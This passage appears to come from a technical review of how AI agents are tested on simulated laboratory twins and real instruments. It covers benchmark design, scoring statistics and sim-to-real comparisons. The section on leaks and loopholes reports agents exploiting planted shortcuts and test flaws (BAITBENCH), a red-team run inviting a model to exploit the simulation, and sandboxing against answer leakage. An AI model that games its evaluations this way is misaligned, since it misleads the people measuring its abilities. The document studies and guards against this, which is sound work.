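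A mismatch between simulation and experiment can have several causes. The iodide reaction that Darvish and colleagues simulated went faster in the simulation than on the bench. The rate constant may have been too high, but weaker peroxide or a cooler beaker than the simulation assumed would also have slowed the real reaction. Measuring the peroxide concentration and the temperature takes a few minutes and should come before any change to the rate constant.

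The pattern of errors may help narrow down their cause before anyone runs a control. In the ten aldol tests, the errors at 57 °C were 1, 5 and 9 points after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. The robot dispensed the same volumes in every test, so a pipetting fault should have affected the cooler runs too. A saturated detector is also unlikely, because the instrument read 91% in test 7 without trouble. If the reactor had been cooler than its thermometer indicated, the largest error would have come at 5 minutes, when the yield depends most strongly on the rate. Instead, the errors grew with time, which is consistent with the product slowly breaking down at high temperature.

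As a control, the builder can heat pure benzylideneacetone with the usual sodium hydroxide but no benzaldehyde at 57 °C for 15 minutes. If about 12% of the benzylideneacetone disappears, breakdown would account for nearly all of the error, and the builder should add that reaction to the process model. If it does not break down, the builder has to look for a side reaction that needs benzaldehyde.

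## Building a test of AI agents on a laboratory twin

When an AI agent is tested on a laboratory twin, the agent sends a request, the twin returns a result, and a scoring rule is used to grade the agent's actions or conclusions. The builder must first decide which ability to test, because a twin realistic enough to test one ability may be useless for another.

### Five abilities and where to test them

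An agent in charge of the aldol reactor would have to write protocols that the equipment can run, load samples into the chromatograph and choose the next conditions. It would also have to work out why a run's reported yield was 0%, and whether side products explain the lower yield at high acetone concentrations. An agent may be good at some of these tasks and poor at others, so a single score for all of them is hard to interpret.

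| Ability | Suitable environment | What the environment cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a runnable protocol | Rule-based model of the deck | Whether the experiment gives a correct result |
| Operating equipment | Physics simulation with a robot arm and cameras | Handling of objects that the simulation models badly |
| Choosing experiments | Replay of past results, or a simulator | In a replay, any experiment that nobody has run |
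| Diagnosing faults | Twin built from a laboratory's records | Faults that the records do not cover |
| Drawing conclusions | Stored data, or virtual instruments that return them | Whether the agent could have collected good data itself |

The simulator that Delley and colleagues built into VERID is already nearly a test of agents' protocols, since one could count how many of an agent's command blocks run without an error. The simulator is deterministic, so two agents that submit the same commands from the same starting state get the same result. The assay rules of Setty and colleagues could extend the test to contamination, but the results might be less consistent because a language model applies the rules.

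A builder can test how an agent chooses experiments with a replay environment, which returns the stored result of a past experiment when the agent requests it. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) includes five tests of this kind, made from published data, and a sixth made from a surrogate model. One uses 2,764 recorded Suzuki reactions, a common way of joining two carbon fragments. The agent orders 48 reactions in each of four rounds, so it sees about 7% of the results. It then submits a program that ranks reactions it could not order. To pass, the agent must have found at least 32 of the 168 best reactions, and its program must rank the hidden ones well. The best reactions are identified by comparing only those that use the same starting materials, so an agent gains nothing by picking an easy pair.

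GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its trials, the highest rate of the ten agents. Across all agents, 129 trials failed. In 34 of these, the agent found enough good designs but ranked the hidden designs poorly. In 29, it ranked the hidden designs well enough but found too few good ones, and in 66 it failed at both. Finding good designs and learning what makes them good are therefore partly separate abilities, which a pass rate alone does not distinguish.

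A replay has no result for a temperature between two recorded ones, or for a control that the original researchers never ran. A simulator can compute one if its equations cover that experiment. In *BoxingGym* (2025), each environment has hidden parameters $\theta$. The agent chooses an experimental design $d$ and receives a random outcome $y$ drawn from the distribution $p(y \mid \theta, d)$. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), BoxingGym scores an agent's predictions, how informative its experiments were, and how well it can explain its findings to a novice. SciGym, presented in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (2025), uses models of biological systems in the same way. All six language models tested on 137 small systems did worse as the systems became more complex.

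*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scored measurement and analysis separately. Its virtual physics instruments mostly interpolate between recorded measurements. Agents met 70 to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28 to 46% of those for analysing them. When agents were given clean data directly, their analysis scores rose by 26 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 46% to 79%. Much of the apparently poor reasoning therefore came from the burden of running the session or from flaws in the data the agents had collected. These were older models, so the percentages are probably out of date. The virtual instruments also leave out drift and hysteresis (the dependence of a reading on earlier settings), so agents rarely have to judge how long to wait for a reliable reading.

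### How TwinLab-Bench works

TwinLab-Bench tests whether an agent can design experiments and use them to find out what is actually happening in a laboratory. Wan and Zhu chose its 52 tasks from about 375 candidate sources, including open notebooks, raw instrument files and published datasets. Twenty tasks come from the physical sciences, 20 from the life sciences and 12 from engineering. Forty-nine follow the records of real laboratories, and the other three combine real background data with a problem documented elsewhere.

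For each task, Wan and Zhu picked a cutoff in the record. The agent receives the notebooks, data and provisional conclusions from before the cutoff. The hidden answer comes from later material in the record, such as a notebook entry, a correction or a reanalysis. In one task, a laboratory had measured the protein in six cell extracts and wanted to compare them. The record later showed that the reading came from the soap in the buffer, not from the cells. A sensible agent might ask for a measurement of the buffer alone.

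In 37 of the 52 tasks, the agent must decide which of a laboratory's conclusions hold. In one of these, it uses Arcadia Science's yeast spectra to judge how far to trust the reported performance of the model that identifies strains. In five other tasks, the agent must find the cause of a clear failure and a procedure that works, and in the remaining ten it must produce a plan towards a research goal. Eleven of the 52 tasks offer no experiments, so the agent can only analyse existing data.

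Three AI agents take part in a run: the one under test, one that plays the laboratory, and a judge.

1. The agent under test describes an experiment in ordinary language, with its materials, settings, order of steps and number of repeats.
2. The laboratory agent searches the records. If the laboratory ran that experiment on comparable material, it returns the recorded result.
3. If not, it runs a calculator, a deterministic program that Wan and Zhu wrote for that task, for example by fitting a physical model to the laboratory's measurements.
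4. It reports the numbers in the instrument's own format. Independent samples get random noise equal to the measured repeatability.
5. The software charges the experiment to the budget and records any material it used up.
6. The agent under test submits a report, and the judge compares it with the hidden answer.

The calculators cover only settings near the recorded ones, and each extrapolation needs a written justification, usually from the literature. In a task on oyster metabolism, the calculator has to predict rates below 26 °C. It uses a $Q_{10}$, the factor by which a rate rises for every 10 °C of warming:

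$$r(T) = r(26) \times Q_{10}^{\,(T-26)/10}$$

In this task, lowering the temperature from 26 °C to 16 °C divides the rate by 3.52, which leaves 28% of the original rate. If neither the record nor the literature gives guidance on a quantity, the agent is not charged and receives a notice that the simulation cannot provide that quantity.

Budgets are measured in units such as laboratory days or wells. Most are one to three times what an expert solution from the record would use, with a median of 1.6. An agent can therefore test a few plausible explanations but not all of them. Some materials are also scarce, and an agent that uses them up too early cannot get more.

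The judge grades each task against a list of items. It checks some items by whether the report states the correct answer, and others by whether the agent obtained evidence for it during the run. An agent that misses full credit on any of the few core items scores 0 for the whole task. An average of 45 out of 100 is therefore closer to a model solving about half the tasks and getting nothing for the rest than to it being about half right on most of them. The expert solutions averaged 97.8 when Wan and Zhu ran them through the same system, which shows that the tasks are solvable.

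### Scores and common mistakes

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 45.0, and its runs cost $424. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2 for $141, GPT-6.1 Sol 31.7 for $46, and GPT-6 Astra 30.7 for $309. GPT-6 Luna at medium reasoning effort scored lowest, at 5.4.

Most models attempted each task only once, so small differences in score may be due to chance. DeepSeek-flash scored 15.9, 21.4 and 21.9 in three runs of the whole set. In their statistical comparison, Wan and Zhu could distinguish the two agents in 66 of the 75 pairs whose averages differed by at least 10 points, but in only 2 of the other 61. Fable's lead of 4.8 points over Opus is therefore weak evidence that Fable is the better experimenter.

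Opus failed 16 of the 33 tasks that need experiments. In seven, it accepted an explanation without running a test that could have ruled it out, as in the oyster assay with the faulty 1-microlitre transfer. In four, it chose a procedure on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. In the other four, it misread results or wrote a faulty report. Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for the eight failed runs that had spent at least 90% of theirs, and only two then passed.

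Opus also wrote a plan before each run. It lost credit on 11 decisions that the plan had stated in full. In nine of those cases, it carried out the planned experiment but then made a mistake when interpreting the readings or writing the report. A test that graded only the plan would have missed these nine errors.

### How closely the replies match real data

A language model could simulate the laboratory without any records, but its numbers would be made up. Wan and Zhu tested this by replaying requests from the expert solutions to 12 tasks. For 63 of these requests, the record contained the true answer. A language model given only the task description deviated from the record in 41% of its replies, compared with 14% when it also had the raw materials and 2% for the full system, which added search tools and calculators. When Wan and Zhu repeated requests in a second session, the three versions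 gave inconsistent answers 31%, 8% and 4% of the time, respectively.

The 2% measures how reliably the system finds and reports stored data. It is weak evidence about new experiments, because the comparison used only requests that the record could answer. The held-out tests are more relevant to new experiments. For three tasks, involving a particle detector, protein filaments gliding over a coated surface, and background fluorescence in a clam assay, Wan and Zhu hid some of the recorded conditions and had a separate session rebuild the calculators without them. The median errors mentioned earlier, 0.74% between recorded conditions and 2.47% beyond them, come from these tests. In a second round, they hid all the data for one surface coating, and the rebuilt calculator predicted the average gliding speed on it to within 0.6%.

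These percentages look excellent, but over both rounds only 19 of the 29 hidden readings fell within twice the measured repeatability. If the calculators were perfect and the scatter followed a normal distribution, about 95% of readings should do so, which would be 27 or 28 of the 29. To bring the share down to 66%, the total error would need a standard deviation of about 2.1 times the repeatability. The calculators' own errors would then be

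$$\sqrt{2.1^2 - 1^2} \approx 1.8$$

times as large as the measurement scatter. This is a rough estimate from few readings, but the calculators clearly add errors of their own.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the effect under study. An error of 2% would not mislead an agent looking for a 30% loss of sample. But if the calculator wrongly puts two conditions 2% apart, an agent comparing them could repeat both measurements 20 times, average away the simulated noise and confidently report a difference that does not exist. Because the noise matches the instrument's repeatability, the agent could not detect the calculator's error from the readings. Wan and Zhu found that the hidden conditions did not change any judgement on the scoring items, which suggests that the tasks mostly depend on larger effects.

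Across 831 runs, 53% of the readings came directly from the records and 23% from calculators fitted to the same laboratory's data. Most of the rest seem to have come from calculators based on other sources, such as published values. To see how much the calculators' extrapolations matter, Wan and Zhu replaced them in six tasks with equally plausible alternatives. In the oyster task, they lowered the $Q_{10}$ from 3.52 to 2.0, which raises the predicted rate at 16 °C from 28% to 50% of the rate at 26 °C. The changes affected 12 to 44% of the calculators' outputs, depending on the task.

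Three models then attempted the altered tasks. The pass or fail verdict changed in 2 of the 12 cases that could be compared directly with an earlier run. In both, the agent had analysed a different part of the recorded data, so the new extrapolation did not cause the change. In a task on radiocarbon dating, however, one agent measured very small samples whose readings depended entirely on an extrapolated value, and its recommendation changed. The test is also weaker than it looks because some agents never requested the altered readings, including all three in a task on fruit flies.

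All these checks compare the system with past records. Wan and Zhu did not run new experiments to check the readings that the calculators predict. If a notebook contains a mislabelled sample that nobody noticed, the readings and the hidden answer may contain the same mistake.

TwinLab-Bench also leaves out physical operation. An agent that asks for a 1-microlitre transfer does not have to write the command, position the tip or notice that a tube is empty. A high score is therefore evidence of good experimental judgement on problems like these, but not of the ability to operate a liquid handler.

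### Changing the hidden cause

An agent may reach the right answer because it remembers the published study or makes a good guess. To check for this, Wan and Zhu replaced the true cause in 11 tasks with another documented cause of the same kind of problem. They changed the calculator and the hidden answer but left the agent's files unchanged. An agent that relied on memory would still give the original answer.

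In one task, the agent never ran an experiment that involved the altered part. In eight of the other ten, its conclusion followed the new cause. In another, it got only the direction right, and in the last, its conclusion fitted the new cause but the agent had not verified it. No agent mentioned the original study in any run. The agents evidently used their readings in most cases, but ten tasks are too few to estimate how often they would fail to.

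Wan and Zhu also set the budget to zero for 33 tasks in which the agent's files lacked the decisive data. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash failed all 33. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed six of them, and at least one model passed 28. The zero-budget failures only weakly suggest that the models couldn't guess the answers, because the scoring requires evidence from the agent's own experiments, so even a correct guess could have failed. A separate test without data or tools measured guessing more directly, and Opus worked out the answer to only two of the 52 tasks.

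Each altered task required a documented alternative cause and a revised calculator. Qiu, Li and Wang (2026), in *ChemWorld*, made such changes routine by building the whole laboratory out of equations. They describe a simulated world as

$$\mathcal{W} = (W_{\text{pub}}, \theta)$$

where $W_{\text{pub}}$ contains everything the agent may know about how the world is put together, and $\theta$ contains the hidden laws and material properties. A researcher can change one element of $\theta$ and keep the task, the instruments, the actions and even the random noise the same. Any difference in the results must then come from that one change.

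One of their changes affects extraction, in which a product divides between water and an organic solvent. If $K$ is the ratio of its concentrations in the solvent and in the water, and the two volumes are equal, the share in the solvent is

$$\frac{K}{1+K}$$

The altered world replaces $K$ with $K^{1.75}$. For a product with $K = 4$, this raises the share from 80% to 92%. An agent that reported 80% in both worlds would be relying on what it expected to see.

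ChemWorld can also replay an experiment exactly, including its failures. If an agent tries to separate two layers before they have formed, the software rejects the step, applies any penalty set for a failed attempt and leaves the mixture unchanged. It restores the random number generator too, so the mistake does not alter the noise in later readings. Any difference between two agents' results therefore comes from their actions. This is impossible in a real laboratory, because no two runs start from exactly the same state.

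So far, Qiu and colleagues have tested the software more than the agents. They had one agent complete a 15-action experiment, using all four measurements it was allowed, but did not compare models. They also state that the simulated instruments are not digital twins calibrated to particular devices. ChemWorld could show whether an agent notices an unexpected law, but a good score would not show that the agent can predict a particular reactor's yield.

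### Testing whether an agent can operate the equipment

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the physical work that TwinLab-Bench omits. An agent controls a simulated robot arm, sees the bench through three cameras and reads the instruments from their dials and displays. It receives a goal but no procedure. In 30 of the 35 experiments, it must determine a quantity, such as the stiffness of a spring or the concentration of an acid. In the other five, it must build or produce the best result it can, such as the highest yield from a reaction with hidden side reactions.

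The simulation calculates rigid-body motion with a physics engine, and circuits, heat, optics and solution chemistry with standard equations. It draws new hidden values for every attempt. To pass, an agent must give an answer within the tolerance, support it with readings from that attempt and put everything it moved back in place. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 41.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra passed 35.7%, and four of the seven models passed less than 9%.

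Gao and colleagues then took over parts of the work to find out which parts caused the failures. The first four rows below show the percentage of successes on five experiments. The last row covers 27 experiments without a simulated bench.

| Work left to the agent | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving objects and reading instruments, with a written procedure | 20 | 0 | 0 |
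| Planning and reading, with every movement carried out for it | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Reading only | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Calculating the answer from supplied readings | 96 | 96 | 100 |

The agents knew the science but could not reliably grip, place and press things. Perfect depth information and automatic path planning raised the success rates on the 30 measurement tasks by at most 10 points, because the agents still had to handle the objects themselves. The written procedure did not help, and scores were even lower when the agents had both the procedure and the automatic movements. Some agents followed its steps too rigidly, for example by reading a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. Each percentage in the first four rows seems to be based on only about ten attempts, so small differences mean little.

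The third row is the most relevant for a self-driving laboratory whose robots already move plates reliably. The first row matters if the agent has to control a general-purpose arm. Most of these models can do simple experiments if something else moves the equipment, but a builder who reported only the first row would probably conclude that they cannot. *LabUtopia* (2025) similarly separates its 30 simulated laboratory tasks into five levels, from single actions to long procedures with a mobile robot.

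The pass rule also affects the score. Even the three best agents failed to put the bench back in order in 21 to 45% of the attempts that met every other requirement. This would be a real failure in a shared laboratory, but it doesn't show whether the measurement was right, so a test should report it separately.

In the five tasks without a fixed answer, agents often stopped too early. In 80% of these attempts they measured at most one design, although they could succeed only by comparing several. Conditions chosen from textbook theory, without any experiments, would have passed the reaction task only 10% of the time.

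### Leaks, remembered answers and loopholes

Test builders need safeguards against agents scoring well without the ability the test is meant to measure, and against capable agents scoring badly because of faults in the environment.

Leakage means that the environment reveals the answer. The risk is unusually high in TwinLab-Bench because the laboratory agent must be given the hidden truth to return readings consistent with it. The laboratory agent may report only what an experiment would show. If the agent under test asks whether the pipette is at fault, the laboratory agent may say only that this needs a test. Software also scans what the agent under test receives for forbidden text, and the judge checks for leaks. In an audit of 7,808 replies, Wan and Zhu found one that revealed a hidden mechanism and that the judge had missed, but that run scored 0 anyway.

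Keeping the answers on a separate system is safer than asking an agent not to look at them. Wen and Liu run the laboratory software in its own container, which the agent can reach only by ordering experiments. The software keeps the official record of every order, so the agent cannot claim results it never obtained. Cai and colleagues used separate containers for some of their runs. In others, they relied on software that blocks attempts to read the data files, and they describe this software as a best-effort guard.

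Memorisation is harder to rule out if the data are public. Without tools, Opus could name the source of nine TwinLab-Bench tasks but recalled none of their conclusions. It scored 43.3 on those nine and 43.2 on the 22 it did not recognise, so familiarity does not seem to have helped. Fable named 16 sources and recalled one conclusion.

An agent can use general knowledge as a shortcut even if it has never seen the data. In a replay about magnetic alloys, Wen and Liu found that choosing compositions near one known from the literature would find 39 of the best 60. They changed the scoring so that an agent also has to find a second group of good alloys elsewhere. Before releasing each test, they check that methods which order no experiments fail it. As another safeguard, EmbodiedLab draws new hidden values for every attempt, so always giving the same answer, even the best one, would be right only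 4% of the time on average. Unpublished experiments give stronger protection against memorisation, but only until somebody publishes them.

An environment can also refuse a valid experiment. Suppose an agent requests the aldol reaction without a catalyst as a control, and the records contain no such run. If the environment rejects the request, the agent may fail because it thought of a good experiment that the original researchers did not. TwinLab-Bench therefore excludes any run in which the environment refused a relevant experiment that a real laboratory could have done. Wan and Zhu repeated the 5% of runs that were invalidated by refusals, leaks and other faults. In the successful runs they examined, 36% of requests had no counterpart in the expert solution, so the agents had room to follow their own ideas.

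Finally, agents may exploit flaws in the test itself. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges found that agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Telling the agents to produce valid work lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that an automated audit of ten widely used agent tests found 219 design flaws. Repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from 100% to less than 10% in tests without fundamental design flaws.

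On four tasks, Wan and Zhu told Opus that the laboratory was simulated and that it was free to exploit any weakness. All nine of its attempts failed. This is encouraging, but nine failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 28%, and seven of the attempts were simple requests for the answer or for hidden data. In separate runs, they asked Opus to look for flaws. It reported 39, of which 13 were real, and none of those 13 changed the scoring.

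An agent can also benefit from an error in the twin without trying to exploit it. In the earlier ten-test example, an agent told to maximise the yield would be drawn to 15 minutes at 57 °C, where the aldol twin's predicted yield is 9 points too high, and would get credit for a yield the reactor cannot produce. Its requests would look like good experimental work, so a search for cheating would find nothing. The builder can prevent this by scoring only conditions within the range where the twin passed validation, or by running the agent's final choice in the real laboratory.

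## Finding out whether scores on a twin predict performance in a real laboratory

A twin can predict every reading in its validation tests to within tolerance and still give an agent the wrong score, because the agent may choose conditions that the builder did not test. An agent looking for a high yield may be drawn to conditions where the twin overestimates it, as in the aldol example. An agent's mistakes can also create situations that no trained chemist would have created and that the calibration data probably don't cover, such as a plate with buffer in half the wells and water in the rest.

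Small failures also add up over a long run. Suppose a protocol has 20 steps, each step works 98% of the time on the bench, and the failures are independent. The share of runs in which all 20 steps succeed is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$$

On a twin where every step works, the same protocol succeeds every time, which can hide a large difference between agents. On the bench, an agent that noticed every failed step and repeated it once would finish 99% of its runs, while one that never checked would finish 67%.

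Real laboratories also have faults that a twin may lack. At A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can halt the robots until a student logs in to help, as Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*. A builder can add such faults to a twin only after somebody has thought of them, and a fault that nobody expected is a harder test for an agent. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks measurement quality on a real mass spectrometer, along with a program that replays the recorded data. The paper notes that a fixed workflow is easy to write once somebody knows what happened during a run.

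An agent may also get information from a twin that no sensor in the laboratory provides. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that write programs for robots and laboratory equipment. It describes a robotics test, Embodied First Exam, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the tasks when it could read the full state of the simulation and restart without limit. The model solved 30% of the same tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and, by default, no way to reset.

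### How to run a paired study

No study published since 2025 appears to have given the same AI agents the same tasks in a chemistry or biology laboratory and on its twin. Li and colleagues found the same gap in robotics, where most results for code-writing agents come from simulation alone. A study that filled the gap could work as follows:

1. Freeze the twin, and freeze each agent's model version, instructions and tools.
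2. Draw the tasks at random from the work that the laboratory wants an agent to do.
3. Give the agent the same information and the same budget of materials, experiments and time in both settings.
4. Run every agent on every task several times in each setting, without letting it remember earlier runs.
5. Shuffle the order of agents and tasks on the bench.
6. Leave real faults in, and record every time a person steps in.
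7. Have someone who does not know which agent or setting produced a result grade it by the same rule.
8. Publish both results for every task as well as the averages.

The time budget has to include the agent's reasoning time. A simulation can be paused while an agent reasons for ten minutes, but a reaction or a cell culture continues.

Shuffling the order of runs is as important here as in validating a twin. Li and colleagues cite a case in which a robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in none of 8 from the same starting positions after somebody had reorganised the laboratory. If one agent had run before the move and another after it, the comparison would have been worthless.

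Without repeated bench runs, researchers cannot tell the twin's errors from ordinary variation between runs. If an agent succeeds at a task 67% of the time, two bench runs will both pass or both fail only 56% of the time. Even the best prediction, which is always "pass", would match a single run only 67% of the time. Simulations can vary too. In another study in the survey, 22 of 100 simulated robot trials changed outcome when researchers reran them with the same random seeds.

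Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance, unless they use a statistical test designed for early stopping. Li and colleagues simulated stopping an ordinary test as soon as it favoured a new robot policy. This procedure accepted 16% of the changes that brought no real improvement, about three times the intended rate.

Agents should not grade their own work, because language models controlling a robot sometimes judged that they had succeeded when they had failed, as *From Language to Action* (2026) reports. AI judges also make mistakes, and one that Li and colleagues describe accepted 61 of 101 failed robot runs as successes. The grader should also check the instrument's own log, because software can silently drop an agent's command and leave a reported result with no measurement behind it, as *APEXA* (2026) warns.

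Some faults in a real laboratory, such as a power cut, would stop any agent. Researchers should keep the affected runs in the main analysis, because a laboratory that uses the agent will have power cuts too. They can also do a second analysis that excludes those runs under a rule set in advance.

Testing five agents on 40 tasks in the real laboratory, with each agent attempting each task three times, would take 600 runs. At an hour per run, that is 25 days of continuous operation, which is substantial but feasible.

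### Forty tasks in both settings

Suppose one agent attempts 40 tasks on a twin and on the bench, with these invented results:

| | Passes on the bench | Fails on the bench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the twin** | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| **Fails on the twin** | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| **Total** | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The nine tasks in the upper right are false passes, and the two in the lower left are false fails. The twin and bench results match on the other 29 of the 40 tasks (15 + 14), or 72.5%.

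That figure flatters the twin, because some agreement would occur by luck. A useless twin that failed the agent on everything would still agree with the bench on 23 of the 40 tasks, or 57.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that we would expect if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated:

$$p_e = 0.60 \times 0.425 + 0.40 \times 0.575 = 0.485$$

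$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.725 - 0.485}{1 - 0.485} \approx 0.47$$

A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The twin's verdicts are therefore better than chance, but by much less than 72.5% suggests.

Someone deciding whether to trust a pass needs a different number, the real pass rate after a pass on the twin:

$$\frac{15}{24} = 62.5\%$$

With only 24 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 79%. The false-pass rate among real failures answers another question, namely how often the twin misses a task that the agent cannot do:

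$$\frac{9}{23} \approx 39\%$$

The share of tasks passed on the twin that the agent can also do in the real laboratory depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose the laboratory moves on to harder work, and the agent can really do only 20% of the tasks. If the twin still passes 15 in 17 of the tasks the agent can do and 9 in 23 of those it cannot, the agent could really do only about 36% of the tasks it passed on the twin. A laboratory that still used the earlier figure of 62.5% would greatly overestimate how many of those tasks the agent could do.

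The twin also gives a higher overall pass rate than the bench, 60% against 42.5%. Even this gap could be due to chance. If false passes and false fails were equally likely, 11 disagreements would split nine to two or more unevenly about 6.5% of the time. Forty tasks are enough to show that a twin is far from perfect, but too few to measure its error precisely.

### Why ranking five agents proves little

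Suppose instead that a study finds that five agents rank in the same order on the twin and on the bench. This would be weak evidence that the twin's scores predict bench scores, because the rankings can match when the scores do not. Agents that score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50% on the twin might score 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25% on the bench. The rankings would be identical, but the best agent would fail more than half of its real tasks.

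The ranking may also mostly reflect the agents' general ability rather than their skill at laboratory work. If the five agents range from a small model to the strongest one available, a mathematics quiz might produce the same ranking. A ranking is more informative when the agents are close in general ability, but then chance can easily reverse it. If one agent's true pass rate is 60% and another's is 50%, testing each on 40 independent tasks puts them in the wrong order about 18% of the time.

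Five agents are also too few for a reliable correlation. If their scores on the twin and the bench have a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99, assuming normally distributed scores. Li and colleagues report correlations with reality of 0.90 and 0.51 for two simulations of one robot cell, but each came from only ten combinations of task and policy, too few to show that the correlations differ.

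*NeutronGym* (2026) tests whether AI models can design neutron instruments in simulation. Its main test has 16 tasks with one attempt each, which the paper calls too few to rank models. The best model passed 7 of the 16, so its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%.

Choosing the agent with the highest score adds a further error, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. In a simulation that Li and colleagues cite, choosing the best of 27 noisy evaluations, each with 100 trials, overstated the winner's true success rate by 9.8 percentage points. An agent selected on a twin will probably do somewhat worse on the next test, even if the twin is perfect.

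### The nearest paired study used household robots

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems in a real home and in a simulation reconstructed from that home. One was Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra. The other two were learned policies that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Each system attempted 30 versions of every task in each setting. The scores below are out of 100, with the simulated score first.

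| System | Average of five skills | Handling objects | Coping with disturbances | Open-ended housework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34.2 → 31.9 | 35.8 → 33.0 | 26.8 → 24.0 | 8.7 → 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 → 13.5 | 11.8 → 10.7 | 42.7 → 30.0 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 → 8.2 | 14.5 → 10.0 | 9.2 → 10.5 | 2.4 → 0.0 |

The averages fell by only 0.3 to 4.3 points, and the three systems stayed in the same order. This is encouraging, though a random ranking would match that order one time in six. The results for separate skills are less reassuring, because the two learned policies swapped ranks in handling objects and in open-ended housework, and InternVLA-A1.5 lost nearly 13 points in coping with disturbances.

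Mao and colleagues report average scores but not which attempts succeeded in both settings, so the false-pass rate is unknown. An agent could score 34 in simulation and 32 in reality while failing largely different tasks. The result also may not hold in a laboratory, because picking up a hat tolerates larger errors than putting a plate into a reader with a millimetre of clearance.

Other simulations transfer much less well. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports a severe drop in performance when an agent trained in simulation moved to the real system. A good match between one twin and its real counterpart therefore doesn't justify trusting another twin.

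### An agent on a live chromatograph and on replayed data

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, used the same kind of agent on a real laboratory instrument and on a replay, but in effect gave it a different task in each. The instrument was a liquid chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. Chemists had prepared a plate of 28 wells to find out which of six oxidants, and at which of four doses, produced the largest amount of an organic dye. The agent could choose the next well to inject, interpret the result and rank the conditions.

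On the live instrument, 26 of the 28 wells gave usable data. The agent flagged the other two as possible failed transfers. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Its choice of best condition agreed with an independent analysis of the same data, and three chemists judged its identification of the product sound. But the researcher had told it to measure every well, so this run could not show whether it would choose wells sensibly on a limited budget.

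Liu and colleagues tested that ability on the replay. A simulated instrument returned the stored file for each well the agent selected. The 23 campaigns each allowed between 1 and 28 injections. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It found the best well in all 14 campaigns that allowed at least eight injections.

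Those 14 successes all came from one plate, and a random order is a weak baseline. The best well contained the highest dose of its oxidant, so a fixed rule that began with the highest dose of each of the six oxidants would have reached it within six injections. That rule is easier to pick with hindsight, but a chemist might well have started that way.

The budget also changed the agent's behaviour. With 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well only at injection 21. A paired study that gave an agent a large budget on the twin and a small one in the real laboratory would compare two different strategies.

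In the live run, the software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, in some cases because another session was using the instrument or the instrument's queue was full. The agent adapted, which is useful evidence about its ability to work in a shared laboratory. A replay of stored files would not normally produce these events, so a score from the replay alone would not have reflected this ability.

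### VERID's self-play with dye mixtures

Delley and colleagues show how a laboratory can score an agent on real equipment at low cost. In the dye-identification experiment mentioned earlier, a program used the workcell to prepare four mixtures of two food dyes each. The agent received the camera images, the four pure dyes, one 96-well plate and a limited number of tips. A separate plate reader supplied the correct answers.

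The score is a loss, so lower is better. If $s_i$ is the true share of dye $i$ in the mixture, the scoring rule first calculates

$$\tau_i = \frac{\sqrt{s_i + 0.03}}{\sum_j \sqrt{s_j + 0.03}}$$

It does the same with the agent's answer to get $\hat\tau_i$, and then compares the two:

$$L = \sum_i \tau_i \ln\frac{\tau_i}{\hat\tau_i}$$

Delley and colleagues report the score in millinats, or thousandths of a nat. A further term penalises errors in the total concentration. For a mixture that is half red and half blue, an answer of 60% red and 40% blue receives a penalty of about 4 millinats, and an answer of half red and half green receives about 440. The final score is the average over four mixtures, so one wrong dye in one mixture adds about 110 millinats.

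The final loss of 307 millinats in the trial described earlier was equivalent to naming a wrong dye in nearly three of the four mixtures. That agent wrote down what it had learned about the limits of the camera and the pipettes. The next agent started with these notes but had new mixtures to identify. Its loss was 137 millinats after one round and 58 after a second, about half the loss from naming one wrong dye.

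The drop from 307 to 58 suggests that the notes helped, but it is unclear how much, because the mixtures were different and some pairs of dyes are much harder for a colour camera to distinguish. In another challenge, an agent with no notes reached 85. Agents that had to plan their whole experiment in one round did slightly worse with inherited notes (162) than without them (142). Each figure seems to come from a single run.

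The study also cannot show whether a twin would have predicted these scores. VERID's simulator tracks volumes, tips and positions, but not how a mixture looks to a camera, so the agents could not have attempted the same task on it. A builder could add a model of the dyes and the camera, then test the same agents on the same mixtures in the simulator. Dye mixing would be a good first task for a paired study because the materials are cheap and harmless and the answers can be graded with a plate reader.

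### Other agents on real instruments

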